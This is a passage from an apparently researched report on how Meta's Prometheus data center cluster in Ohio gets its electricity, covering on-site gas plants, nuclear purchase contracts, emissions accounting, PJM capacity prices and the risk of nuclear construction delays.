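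By February 2026, the 30,000 MW of requests had shrunk to 5,642 MW of signed contracts, including 4,842 MW in central Ohio, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. AEP Ohio took this as evidence that many of the requests had been speculative. That is plausible because developers often approach several utilities about the same project. But the tariff may also have discouraged some serious projects or pushed them toward on-site gas.

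Meta had an advantage over newcomers because it already had data centers and substations in New Albany. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* exempts existing customers for now, but not their large expansions. The utility warns that the exemption could change in its pending rate case. Meta still seemed to be short of grid power in mid-2025, when SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* suggested that the company might have to shut down some computing on the hottest summer days.

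In November 2025, Meta and AEP Ohio found another possible power source nearby. AEP Ohio had finished the Green Chapel substation for two Intel chip factories, but it sat unused because Intel had slowed their construction. WYSU's *Meta wants to draw power for unused New Albany electrical substation* (2025) reported that the companies had asked PUCO to let Meta use the substation from January 2026 through December 2028. AEP Ohio would build four temporary lines to Meta's data center, and Meta's payments would cover the full cost of the substation.

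This would put idle equipment to good use, but only temporarily. Intel still plans to open its factories in the early 2030s and will want the power back. Meta will then need another connection or more generation of its own.

### The Socrates gas plants

Meta is avoiding the grid altogether for most of the tents. Williams, a gas pipeline company based in Tulsa, Oklahoma, is building power plants beside them and will run the plants under ten-year contracts, at least the first two of which include an option to extend. The plants are *behind the meter*, meaning they supply the customer directly instead of selling power through the public grid.

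| Plant | Rated capacity | State approval | Start of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates South | 200 MW | June 2025 | August 2026 |
| Socrates North | 200 MW | September 2025 | Expected by the end of November 2026 |
| Socrates the Younger | 250 MW | June 2026 | Planned for the third quarter of 2028 |
| NEO | 500 MW | Pending | Proposed |

Williams' *Socrates North Fact Sheet* (2025) gave the third quarter of 2026 as the target for the first two plants. Socrates South met it, but Socrates North probably didn't. Epoch AI cites drone images from 8 September that show all of North's turbines in place but none running.

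Socrates South took 17 months from the first permit filing to operation, including about 14 months of construction. In *Socrates South Shows the Benefits of Consumer-Regulated Electricity*, Fisher and Abi-Nader (2026) put the typical permitting time for a gas plant in PJM at 7.4 years. They credit House Bill 15, a 2025 Ohio law that clarified that a fully off-grid plant can skip PJM's queue. Both advocate off-grid power, but the project's speed supports their main point. PJM has to study how a new plant will affect everyone else on the grid, and a plant with no grid connection doesn't need that study.

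They also wrote in late August that Socrates South was delivering 200 MW. It was probably producing less. Epoch AI's analysis of infrared video from 31 August suggests that turbines with a combined capacity of 139 MW were running, which is consistent with four of the six tents appearing to be in use.

### How the plants stay on without a grid

A data center on the grid can draw on hundreds of power plants if one fails. Tents that rely on Socrates South have only that plant, so Williams has divided its capacity among many small machines. Each of the first two plants has 15 gas turbines and 15 piston engines, according to Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*. Each plant can produce up to 258 MW under design conditions, although its official rating is 200 MW. Its three largest turbines produce about 22 MW each, so it could lose two of them and still exceed its rating.

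Batteries provide power while another machine starts up, and can smooth out the swings in power demand from training. Satellite images show 45 battery containers at each of the first two plants. Cleanview estimates that each set could supply about 86 MW, assuming the batteries are the same Tesla model that Meta uses at its data center in Bowling Green, Ohio.

Socrates the Younger will have batteries too, to handle fluctuating demand and unplanned outages, but published figures for their capacity differ. Farm and Dairy's *Ohio Power Siting Board approves fifth natural gas power plant* gives 116 MW, while Will-Power's *Notice of Proposed Major Utility Facility*, a legal notice from the Williams subsidiary, lists 339 MW that could run for two hours. The plant's generating capacity is also unclear. In February, Argus Media's *Williams to supply gas, power to meet Ohio demand* (2026) reported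 340 MW, but the state approved 250 MW.

### What the gas plants cost and emit

The first two plants may have cost about $1.6 billion. Williams announced an investment of that size in early 2025 without naming the customer, and an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James linked it to Socrates, according to TipRanks' *Williams data center deal fueled by Ohio Socrates plants, says Raymond James*. That is $4,000 per kilowatt for 400 MW, not far below the $4,400 to $5,100 for Constellation's nuclear uprates. The gas figure includes pipelines and other supply equipment, and the final cost may differ. Meta also has to pay for a lot of gas, whereas uranium is a small part of a nuclear plant's costs. But Meta gets the gas power in a year and a half, while Vistra's first uprate is not due until 2031.

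Speed also has a cost in efficiency. The turbines are *simple-cycle* machines, which release their hot exhaust instead of using it to make steam for a second turbine. They typically emit around half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If Socrates South and North ran at 80 percent of their rated capacity, their yearly emissions would be roughly:

400 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.80 × 0.5 tonnes ≈ 1.4 million tonnes

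That is about as much as 300,000 American cars emit. Adding Socrates the Younger would bring the total to 2.3 million tonnes a year, not counting methane that leaks from gas wells and pipelines.

The proposed NEO plant would be larger than any of the three. In *Tell the Ohio Power Siting Board*, which urges readers to oppose the plant, Becker (2026) says NEO could emit almost 3.5 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, as well as 243 tons of nitrogen oxides and 197 tons of fine particles. The greenhouse gas figure equals about 0.8 tons per megawatt-hour even if NEO produced 500 MW all year, which is high for turbines of this type. The figure is probably based on every machine, including the spares, running continuously at full power. Actual emissions should be lower, but NEO could still emit more than Socrates South and North combined.

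Becker describes NEO as a fourth plant for Prometheus. With it, Meta would have 1,150 MW of dedicated gas power in New Albany, about as much as the entire cluster might need in mid-2027. Epoch AI's timeline doesn't include NEO, so the plant may be for an expansion beyond the 1 GW that Meta has announced.

Local opposition is growing as the number of gas plants increases. About 25 people spoke at a state hearing on NEO in October, and at least 20 opposed it on environmental grounds (Miller, 2026, *Public hearing on another gas-fired power plant for a data center*). The Ground Rules' *data centers and gas power in New Albany, Ohio*, a residents' campaign site, counts seven gas plants planned or built for the town's data centers, totaling 1,936 MW. The state could decide on NEO as early as 17 December.

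Developers elsewhere in Ohio are also turning to on-site gas power. In November, the state approved two more off-grid plants near Columbus, raising the on-site gas capacity permitted for Ohio data centers from 1.3 to 3.5 GW (Thomas, 2026, *Ohio Regulators Just Approved a Data Center Gas Plant*).

### Physical supply and contracted supply

Prometheus's physical supply is the electricity that reaches its buildings, and its contracted supply is the output Meta pays for, wherever it is generated. The two are the same for the tents beside Socrates South, where Williams burns gas and sends the electricity to Meta's chips over a private line.

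Meta pays for output from the Perry nuclear plant, but the plant is linked to the grid-connected buildings at Prometheus only through the grid they share. If Perry shuts down, other plants make up the difference. But if AEP Ohio's substation in New Albany failed, the buildings that depend on it would lose grid power, even if Perry was still running.

The nuclear contracts therefore don't solve the shortage of power lines in central Ohio. Buying the output of more reactors on Lake Erie would not by itself let Meta bring more power into New Albany. Oklo's planned campus in Pike County is much closer and would add generation within Ohio, but its power would still need capacity on the lines to central Ohio.

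### Does Meta buy enough nuclear energy to match Prometheus?

Over a full year, Meta's purchases from Vistra should easily exceed what Prometheus uses. A data center that drew exactly 1 GW at every hour would use:

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 GWh = 8.76 TWh

At a capacity factor of 92 percent, Perry and Davis-Besse would together generate about 17.5 TWh, twice as much.

| | Energy per year |
|---|---|
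| Prometheus, constant 1 GW load | 8.76 TWh |
| Prometheus, averaging 60 to 80 percent of 1 GW | 5.3 to 7.0 TWh |
| Perry at 92 percent | 10.2 TWh |
| Davis-Besse at 92 percent | 7.3 TWh |

Perry alone would produce enough energy even if the cluster ran at 1 GW all year. If Meta's 1 GW refers only to computing equipment, the site could need as much as 1.3 GW in total, or 11.4 TWh a year, which is more than Perry produces but far less than the two plants produce together. Meta can count the remaining energy toward other data centers.

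A yearly total doesn't show the hours when supply and demand don't match. Perry usually produces more than Prometheus needs, but it produces nothing for weeks during a refueling shutdown. Davis-Besse could cover part of the gap once its contract begins.

### Which power arrives when?

Meta needs most of its electricity in New Albany years before any new reactor could supply it.

| Date | Prometheus and its direct supply | Nuclear contracts |
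|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | First six buildings running on the grid | Meta announces the three deals |
| August 2026 | Socrates South begins operating | |
| December 2026 | Socrates North due to be running | Purchases from Perry due to start |
| December 2027 | Last leased building due to have opened | Purchases from Davis-Besse due to start |
| Third quarter of 2028 | Socrates the Younger and the last tents due | |
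| End of 2028 | Proposed Green Chapel agreement ends | |
| 2030 | | First Oklo reactors, at the earliest |
| 2031 | | First Vistra uprate, at Perry |
| 2032 | | First TerraPower reactors, at the earliest |
| About 2036 | First Socrates contract ends, unless extended | |

The first Oklo reactors would arrive at least a year after Prometheus is due to be finished, and TerraPower's may not be on the same grid.

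### What "powering Prometheus" can mean

The phrase reasonably describes Meta's yearly energy accounts. From 2027, Meta should be buying at least as much nuclear energy in PJM as Prometheus uses, and that energy goes into the same regional system that supplies the Prometheus buildings on the grid. Meta used this meaning in January when it wrote of delivering power "to the grids that support our operations".

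AEP Ohio's lines and Williams's gas plants, rather than reactors, keep Prometheus's chips running, and Meta would need both even if every reactor in the three deals opened on time. The claim that reactors power the site is weakest for its tents. The Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* states that Socrates North "will not be physically connected to the electric power grid", and the other two Socrates plants are also meant to operate off the grid.

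Cleanview expects Meta to connect the tents to the grid after the Williams contracts expire, which for Socrates South would be in about 2036. Meta's contract for Perry should still have about ten years left then. The switch would depend on how many new power lines AEP Ohio had built into central Ohio.

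## Do the deals add clean power, and what do they do to other customers' bills?

About a third of the 6.6 GW would almost certainly be running in 2027 with or without Meta. The contracts for that third protect Meta from high electricity prices but don't lower prices for anyone else in PJM, where capacity now costs 11 times what it did in the year that ended in May 2025. The uprates and new reactors could cut emissions and ease prices, but none is due before 2030.

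### The case against buying from running plants

*Additionality* means that a purchase adds clean power that would not otherwise exist. The usual objection to Meta's largest firm purchase, the existing output of Perry and Davis-Besse, is that it fails this test. Both reactors already run at full power whenever they can, so when Meta switches on a new data center, another plant has to supply the extra power. In PJM, that plant usually burns gas or coal.

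An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If gas plants met all the demand of a new data center that drew 1 GW from the grid all year, the extra emissions would be:

8.76 million MWh × 0.4 tonnes ≈ 3.5 million tonnes a year

A contract with Perry doesn't change that figure, because other customers in PJM were already using the plant's electricity. Meta has only acquired the right to claim that electricity as its own.

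Defenders of such contracts reply, as Meta did about Clinton, that keeping an old reactor open is as good as building a new one. When reactors close, fossil fuel plants usually replace much of their output, and reopening a reactor is difficult and expensive. But this argument applies only to a plant that would otherwise close.

### Would Perry and Davis-Besse have closed?

Their previous owner did plan to close them, but that was before the federal production tax credit that now supports nuclear plants when prices are low. The credit falls by 80 cents for every dollar per megawatt-hour that a plant earns above $25, counting both energy and capacity. Before adjustment for inflation, a plant that meets the law's wage rules would receive:

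| Income from the market, per MWh | Tax credit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | $15 | $40 |
| $30 | $11 | $41 |
| $40 | $3 | $43 |
| $50 | None | $50 |

A single-reactor plant in the United States typically costs around $40 per megawatt-hour to run, so the credit comes close to guaranteeing that Perry and Davis-Besse can cover their costs. The plants may not need the credit for now, because at the latest capacity price, a plant that runs 90 percent of the time earns about $15 per megawatt-hour from capacity alone.

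If prices collapsed before the credit expires at the end of 2032, some of Meta's money would replace a federal subsidy. If the two plants could earn only $30 per megawatt-hour in the market, they would collect about $190 million a year in credits without Meta (17.16 million MWh × $11). If Meta's payments count as income from electricity sales, a contract price well above $44 would reduce those credits to zero. The plants would still be better off with Meta's contract, and taxpayers would save $190 million a year, but the reactors would have kept running either way.

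Meta's contract matters more after 2032, especially for Davis-Besse, whose license expires in 2037. Suppose Vistra had a 70 percent chance of renewing the license and running the plant into the 2040s without the contract, and a 95 percent chance with it. Meta could then reasonably claim credit for a quarter of the plant, or 227 MW on average, from 2037. Nobody outside Vistra knows the real odds, but the example shows how Meta could deserve partial credit for keeping the plant running.

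The US Treasury faced a similar problem when it decided which electricity could qualify hydrogen producers for a tax credit. Its final rules, from January 2025, let a producer treat up to 200 MW from an existing reactor as new if the reactor met tests of financial risk and the producer signed a long contract. The rules don't apply to data centers, but if they did, and both Ohio reactors passed the tests, 400 MW of Meta's 2,176 MW would count as new. As an estimate of the clean power the deal adds, that seems high for the 2020s and perhaps about right for the late 2030s.

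### Do the uprates and new reactors depend on Meta?

Meta can claim much more credit for the 433 MW of uprates. Vistra was studying them before it signed the contracts, and it might have gone ahead with some anyway, given PJM's high prices. But high prices alone have brought PJM very little new capacity. The grid operator's July 2026 auction, for the year from June 2028, attracted only 525 MW of new plants and uprates, according to PJM (2026). Vistra's uprates would add almost as much. Owners have good reason to wait for a long contract, because an uprate takes most of a decade to plan and install, while PJM's auctions set a price for only one year at a time.

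Meta and the Department of Energy have both claimed credit for the 433 MW of uprates. The department, which has offered Vistra a conditional loan for the work, made its claim in October, nine months after Meta. Both could be right if Vistra needs the loan to build the uprates and Meta's payments to repay it. They would be double counting if each claimed the whole benefit.

Once all the uprates are running, they should produce about 3.4 TWh a year. If that replaces power from efficient gas plants, it would avoid about 1.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly what the first two gas plants at Prometheus are likely to emit.

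The new reactors would add capacity to the grid if TerraPower and Oklo built them. Meta is paying for fuel and early development that the two companies would otherwise have to fund themselves. Before the Meta deal, Oklo planned only 30 MW in southern Ohio. But fuel and experienced builders are scarce, so a reactor for Meta could delay one for another customer. In that case, the deals would change who got power first, and the country would gain less than the reactors' full 3.96 GW.

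### How can Meta count the power in its emissions reports?

Most large companies report emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards run by two nonprofits, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. Emissions from purchased electricity are called *Scope 2*. Under its 2015 rules, companies calculate them in two ways.

The *location-based* method uses the average emissions of the local grid. Under this method, a data center that drew 1 GW from PJM all year would have more than 3 million tonnes of emissions, whatever contracts its owner had signed.

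Under the *market-based* method, Meta can report zero emissions for each megawatt-hour of electricity it matches with a certificate from Perry. It doesn't have to show that its purchase led to additional clean generation, and a certificate from Perry, which opened in 1987, counts as much as one from a new reactor.

Companies usually prefer to publicize the market-based figure. Meta says it has "matched" its operations with 100 percent clean and renewable electricity since 2020, POWER Magazine reported, meaning it bought enough certificates to cover its total use each year. Under the current rules, a company can cover electricity it uses on a winter night in Ohio with certificates from a solar farm in Texas, even though the farm produces nothing at night and is on a different grid.

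The Protocol's proposed revision would restrict this by requiring a certificate to come from the same hour in which the company used the electricity, and from a plant whose power could plausibly reach the company, generally one in the same grid region. Smaller companies would be exempt from hourly matching. The organization held a public consultation from October 2025 to January 2026, and also asked whether to exempt contracts that companies had already signed. It planned to publish the final standard in late 2027, and the 2015 rules apply until then.

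Nuclear plants would do well under hourly matching. Suppose a data center draws exactly 1,000 MW from PJM all year, and Perry runs at full power except for a 30-day refueling shutdown. Perry's yearly output would exceed the data center's use, so under the current rules the match would be complete. Under the proposed rules, the surplus from other months could not cover the shutdown:

(8,760 − 720) ÷ 8,760 = 92 percent

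If Davis-Besse ran at full power during Perry's shutdown, the figure would rise to 99 percent. A solar farm with the same yearly output could match at most about half of the data center's use, because it produces nothing at night. Perry and Davis-Besse would also meet the location requirement for a data center in Ohio, but Clinton, which is on MISO's grid, probably would not.

Meta would still have to account for the parts of Prometheus that run on their own gas plants. If Meta treated the gas as fuel it burned itself, the emissions would fall under Scope 1, and Meta could not use certificates to reduce them. Williams owns and operates the plants, so Meta is more likely to treat their output as purchased electricity. Even then, Meta would find it hard to argue under the new rules that Perry's power could reach buildings with no grid connection.

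Meta has supported a different approach through the Emissions First Partnership, a group of companies that also includes Amazon. The partnership wants companies to measure how many tonnes of emissions their purchases avoid, wherever the plants are. A solar farm on a grid full of coal plants would then count for more than one on a grid that is already clean. Supporters of hourly matching say that avoided emissions are hard to measure, because someone has to estimate what would have happened without the purchase.

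Under hourly matching, Meta could get nearly perfect scores by buying from Vistra's Perry and Davis-Besse reactors, which were already running, without reducing emissions at all. The new rules would make claims about time and place more accurate, but they would not test whether the clean power would have been generated without the purchase. If Meta's calculations included a realistic estimate of what would have happened without its contracts, the two reactors' existing output would earn it little credit before the late 2030s.

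### How PJM's capacity auction sets everyone's price

Whether the deals add power also matters for customers' electricity bills, because new supply lowers prices and a change in who buys existing supply does not.

PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year, adds a reserve, and holds an auction to buy enough capacity to cover the total. Plant owners offer capacity at the lowest price they will accept. PJM takes the cheapest offers first, and every seller receives the same price, set where supply meets PJM's demand for capacity. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

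The price can rise steeply when supply is tight. In a small hypothetical market, one group of plants offers 90 MW at $30 per megawatt-day, a second offers 10 MW at $60 and a third offers 5 MW at $300. Existing customers need 100 MW, so the price is $60. If a new data center needs another 4 MW, the price rises to $300.

| Situation | Capacity needed | Price per MW-day | Existing customers pay per day |
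|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | 100 MW | $60 | $6,000 |
| Data center buys from the market | 104 MW | $300 | $30,000 |
| Data center signs a contract with an existing plant | 104 MW | $300 | $30,000 |
| Data center brings a new 4 MW plant | 104 MW | $60 | $6,000 |

In the second case, the data center pays $1,200 a day for its own capacity. Its owner could truthfully say it pays the market price for everything it uses, but other customers pay $24,000 a day more than before. Most of that extra money goes to plants that were already running.

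In the third case, the contract protects the data center from the $300 price but doesn't lower the price for anyone else, because the market has the same plants and the same demand. Meta has done roughly this with the existing output of Perry and Davis-Besse. PJM noted in its July results that customers with their own plants or private contracts aren't exposed to the auction price.

Only the new plant brings the price back down. In the real market, a new plant can take many years to build and a data center only one or two, so prices stay high until the plant is running.

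### What PJM's auctions have cost

PJM's prices rose almost as sharply as those in the example. The prices in the table are from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The last column gives estimates by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets.

| Year, June to May | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Cost attributed to data centers |
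|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |
| **Last four years** | | **$63.6 billion** | **$29.4 billion (46%)** |

Monitoring Analytics (2026) estimated these amounts by comparing each auction's cost with what it would have been without the data centers in PJM's forecast, including those not yet built. According to Utility Dive, unbuilt data centers accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28. Customers are therefore paying more partly because of data centers that may open late or never.

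The data centers' share has fallen since 2025/26, but mainly because of the price cap. Once the price reaches the cap, more demand produces a shortage instead of a higher price. The last two auctions left PJM short of its reliability target, by about 6,500 MW and then 6,831 MW. PJM can probably still meet demand, but with smaller reserves than it considers safe.

Without the cap, the July price would have been $554.72, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. The same amount of capacity would have cost about $28 billion instead of $16.4 billion. The cap came from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. In April 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets, extended it to the auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30, according to Troutman Energy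 Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026). PJM plans to hold the 2029/30 auction in December 2026.

Capacity made up about 16 percent of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, compared with 60 percent for energy, Utility Dive reported. But the cost of capacity is rising much faster than the cost of energy. If a household accounts for 2.5 kilowatts of PJM's peak demand and its supplier passes on the whole cost, it would pay about $25 a month for capacity at the latest price, up from about $2 at the 2024/25 price.

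Some analysts put more of the blame on PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and also criticize the auction's design. Their findings are at least partly compatible with the market monitor's estimates. If PJM's errors made the market look tighter than it was, each new data center would have raised the price more than it should have. Customers could then have avoided the same billions in costs if PJM had fixed the model or if the data centers had not come.

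### Does Meta pay its full costs?

Meta said in its January announcement that it pays "the full costs for energy used by our data centers" and that consumers therefore don't bear these expenses. That may be true of Meta's own bills, including the cost of new lines and substations where a utility charges for them directly. AEP Ohio's special tariff for data centers also protects other customers from paying for unused power lines. But neither Meta's payments nor the tariff covers the increase in everyone else's capacity price.

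Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, thinks data center companies can't avoid raising other customers' costs under PJM's current rules. According to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026), he wants these companies to contract for their own generation. For those that can't, PJM would hold separate auctions with 15-year contracts. Other customers would then pay a price set without the data centers' demand.

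Todd Snitchler, president of the Electric Power Supply Association, which represents Vistra and other competitive power companies, defended the Meta deals. He pointed out that private investors are paying for the uprates, so customers face no compulsory charge on their bills. That is an advantage over the subsidy Ohio tried to create in 2019, which customers would have had to pay. If an uprate costs twice as much as planned, Vistra's shareholders should bear the loss, although the federal loan would expose taxpayers too.

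Snitchler, whose association has an obvious interest in keeping the present system, also argued that "competitive markets shield consumers from risk". PJM's recent auctions make this hard to accept. PJM customers didn't have to guarantee the cost of any plant, but they are paying billions more for capacity that mostly existed already. Vistra has gained from the higher prices at its other plants in PJM.

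Business customers have also complained. After one of the capped auctions, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association objected to "overpaying the same legacy plants", Utility Dive reported. The association wanted customers' money to bring new plants online. Peter Cavan of the energy company Unison Energy estimated that the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW industrial customer would rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to about $70,000 in 2028. Chicago's Citizens Utility Board, which represents households, blamed data center demand and the slow process for connecting new plants to the grid.

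It is impossible to say exactly how much of the increase comes from Prometheus. Its buildings that probably use the grid, including three due in 2027, will have about 560 MW of computing equipment. With cooling and losses, they could draw around 730 MW, about a tenth of PJM's latest shortfall. The tents with their own gas plants add nothing to PJM's demand. Those plants raise emissions, but they are better for other customers' capacity bills than a contract with an existing reactor.

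### What governments asked for in 2026

A week after Meta announced the deals, the Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states published a plan for the market. It would offer new power plants 15 years of guaranteed revenue and limit what existing plants can earn from the capacity market, according to the Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026). Data centers would pay for the new plants unless they had bought new capacity themselves or agreed to cut their use when the grid was short of power.

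By that standard, buying Perry's and Davis-Besse's existing output would not exempt Meta from paying. The uprates and Oklo's reactors could, if they counted as new capacity and came online in time. The cap on existing plants' earnings applies only to PJM's auctions, so it also makes private contracts more attractive to the plants' owners. Vistra can charge Meta whatever price the two companies agree on.

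On 4 March, Meta and six other companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. The others were Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, POWER Magazine reported. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies promised to "build, bring, or buy the new generation resources and electricity needed" for their data centers. They also agreed to pay for new power lines, and to pay for their infrastructure whether or not they use the electricity.

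Meta could argue that buying from Perry meets the promise to buy "electricity", but the pledge also calls for *new* generation. The January deals provide for up to 1,633 MW of new generation in PJM, from the uprates and Oklo's campus. This would be more than enough for Prometheus, but Meta needs the power now and the first of it is due in 2030. The proclamation sets no deadline for matching new demand with new supply.

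### What did PJM and FERC change?

Turning these principles into binding rules has been difficult. In June, FERC ordered PJM and the owners of its power lines to justify or revise their rules for large new users. It suggested defining large users as sites with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). FERC also wanted a standard agreement that would make each user pay for grid upgrades built for it, even if its data center opened late or used less power than planned. Like AEP Ohio's tariff, this deals with power lines, not the price of capacity.

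In August, PJM went further and proposed that large new users bring new capacity or accept an interim service until there was enough capacity for them. FERC rejected both parts of the proposal on 9 October. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, FERC found that the rules either appeared to be outside its authority or had not been shown to be fair. It accepted PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such users.

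FERC has also denied a complaint by the market monitor, which argued that PJM could refuse to connect large users it lacked the capacity to serve, RTO Insider reported. So as of December 2026, no general PJM rule requires Meta to bring new power for a new data center, and Meta's contracts for new reactors and uprates are voluntary.

PJM's other main proposal is a one-time *backstop* purchase of new capacity, on contracts of up to 15 years. It planned to start taking offers at the end of September, but FERC suspended the plan for five months over three issues, including how to divide the cost. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’ as country’s largest grid operator delays power*). PJM filed a revised plan on 29 October and now hopes to begin on 1 March 2027.

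PJM would pay an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). That is almost exactly the price the July auction would have produced without its cap. PJM would in effect pay new plants the uncapped price while holding existing ones to $325. If it bought the full 6,800 MW at the maximum price, it would spend about $1.4 billion a year, far less than the extra $12 billion or so customers would pay if every plant received the uncapped price.

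The purchase may be much smaller. After utilities lowered their forecasts of data center demand, analysts at Jefferies estimated that PJM might need as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At the maximum price, that would cost about $130 million a year. Lower demand would help the grid's reliability, but the new forecasts also suggest that customers may be paying July's price partly for data centers that utilities no longer expect by 2028.

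Private contracts for new capacity will reduce the amount PJM buys in its backstop procurement. An early draft of the plan excluded license extensions and some kinds of uprate at existing plants, according to Ascend Analytics' *Key Implications of PJM’s Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process*. Meta's purchase of existing output therefore seems unlikely to count. Vistra's uprates seem more likely to count because they add generating capacity, but they would come at least three years after the 2028/29 shortage that PJM is trying to cover.

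PJM wants to divide the cost according to how much large users' demand grows between the summer of 2026 and 2028/29. That method would favor Prometheus's first six buildings, which were running by January 2026, because PJM would treat their demand as existing. Only the three leased buildings due in 2027, which could draw about 250 MW, would clearly count as growth. PJM would charge the companies that supply electricity in each area, and their contracts and state rules would determine how much of the cost they passed on to Meta.

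## Will the new reactors be built on time, and who pays if they are not?

Meta's first new reactors will probably start two or three years after the best-case dates of 2030 and 2032, and most of the planned 3.96 GW is unlikely to be running by 2035. Under the disclosed terms, Meta and the developers' investors would take most of the direct losses. But taxpayers and electricity customers could also end up paying, as they did for several earlier nuclear projects that went wrong.

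### Vogtle and the NuScale project

Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia are the only reactors both started and finished in the United States in more than 30 years. The best-known attempt to build small reactors was the Carbon Free Power Project, in which a group of mostly Utah towns planned to buy power from six NuScale reactors in Idaho. *Southern Company's Troubled Vogtle Nuclear Project* (Schlissel, 2022) is the source for Vogtle's original plan in the table, and *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026) is the source for its final cost. The NuScale costs are based on *Nuclear reactor deal collapse challenges Portland company's clean energy plan* (OPB, 2023).

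| | Vogtle 3 and 4 | NuScale's project for Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | About 2,200 MW | 462 MW |
| Earlier cost estimate | Slightly over $14 billion | About $5.3 billion |
| Latest cost | About $35 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Latest cost per kilowatt | $15,900 | $20,100 |
| Planned opening | April 2016 and April 2017 | 2029 |
| Outcome | Opened in July 2023 and April 2024 | Canceled in November 2023, before construction |

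Each Vogtle reactor opened about seven years late. The cost depends on what is counted. In Power Magazine's *What Was Learned from Building New Nuclear Reactors?*, the engineer who monitored construction for Georgia's regulator put it at $36 billion. The owners also received $3.7 billion because Westinghouse, the original builder, went bankrupt in 2017, according to S&P Global (2024), but that covered less than a fifth of the $21 billion overrun.

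Westinghouse had started building before it finished the detailed design. Workers then had to redo a lot of work that failed inspection, which Reuters Events' *Vogtle’s troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus* describes as a significant source of delay. Delay was expensive because thousands of people stayed on the payroll and interest kept adding up. *Direct Testimony of Don Grace*, given to the regulator, put the cost at roughly $100 million a month.

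Customers paid for much of this before the plant produced any power. Regulators estimated that Georgia Power, the plant's main owner, would collect $4.1 billion in advance charges, or $913 per customer (Fortune, 2023).

The NuScale project failed much earlier and cost far less. It began in 2015 as a plant of twelve 50 MW reactors, according to Nuclear News' *DOE-NE’s handling of failed CFPP* (2026). The partners later switched to 60 MW reactors, and then to six 77 MW reactors. The target price of power rose from $55 to $89 per megawatt-hour, E&E News' *NuScale cancels first-of-a-kind nuclear project as costs surge* reported. NuScale blamed interest rates and inflation, which had more than doubled the price of some components.

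Most of the towns and utilities that might have bought power from NuScale's cancelled project refused to take on the risks of a first-of-a-kind plant, according to Environment+Energy Leader's *Utah Utilities, NuScale Cancel Nuclear Energy Project* (2023). By then DOE had spent $232 million of a $1.4 billion award, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). NuScale reimbursed its customers for about $50 million of development costs. The buyers withdrew before anyone had poured concrete, when abandoning a reactor costs least.

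### Do repeat reactors get cheaper?

American history gives little support for the hope that later Natrium and Aurora units will cost much less than the first. Couture and van de Wiel, of the consultancy E3 Analytics, see "no discernible learning curve" in 50 years of building nuclear plants. They found that 75 American plants started between 1966 and 1977 cost 2.1 to 3.8 times their initial estimates, after inflation. Five Western projects started since 2000 overran their budgets by about 180 percent on average.

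*Nuclear energy could double by 2050* (Lam, 2026), which summarizes a study by the Energy Transitions Commission, reports that similar designs cost four to nine times as much in the United States and Europe as in China and South Korea. It attributes the gap partly to cheap finance and partly to building the same design repeatedly. DOE officials have said that even at Vogtle, the second reactor was 20 to 30 percent cheaper to build than the first.

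Repetition seems to help when the same people build the same plant without a long break. Oklo's plan for 16 identical reactors on one site fits that description fairly well, if Oklo doesn't change the design again. TerraPower's plan fits less well because its first units for Meta would be a new two-reactor version of the plant, and Hyundai might build them while a different contractor finishes Kemmerer.

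Even experienced builders run late. Chinese reactors started between 2010 and 2020 took about 45 percent longer to build than planned, according to Couture and van de Wiel. If Oklo gets a license for Ohio in mid-2028 and its three-year construction schedule slips by the same proportion, its first reactor there would open in late 2032. If TerraPower began building Meta's first pair in mid-2027 on a five-year schedule and slipped as much, the pair would open in the autumn of 2034. Both dates are optimistic, because Vogtle slipped by far more and TerraPower still hasn't announced a site for Meta's reactors.

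### Why these reactors could do better

Regulators are now moving faster. The NRC finished its safety review of Kemmerer nine months early and now has 18 months to decide on each new application. Bloomberg's *A Global Nuclear Power Renaissance Isn’t Living Up to the Hype* (2026) describes an $80 billion federal plan to subsidize new plants. Most of that is for large Westinghouse reactors. It could help Meta's suppliers by giving welders, forges and inspectors steady work, but it could also increase competition for them.

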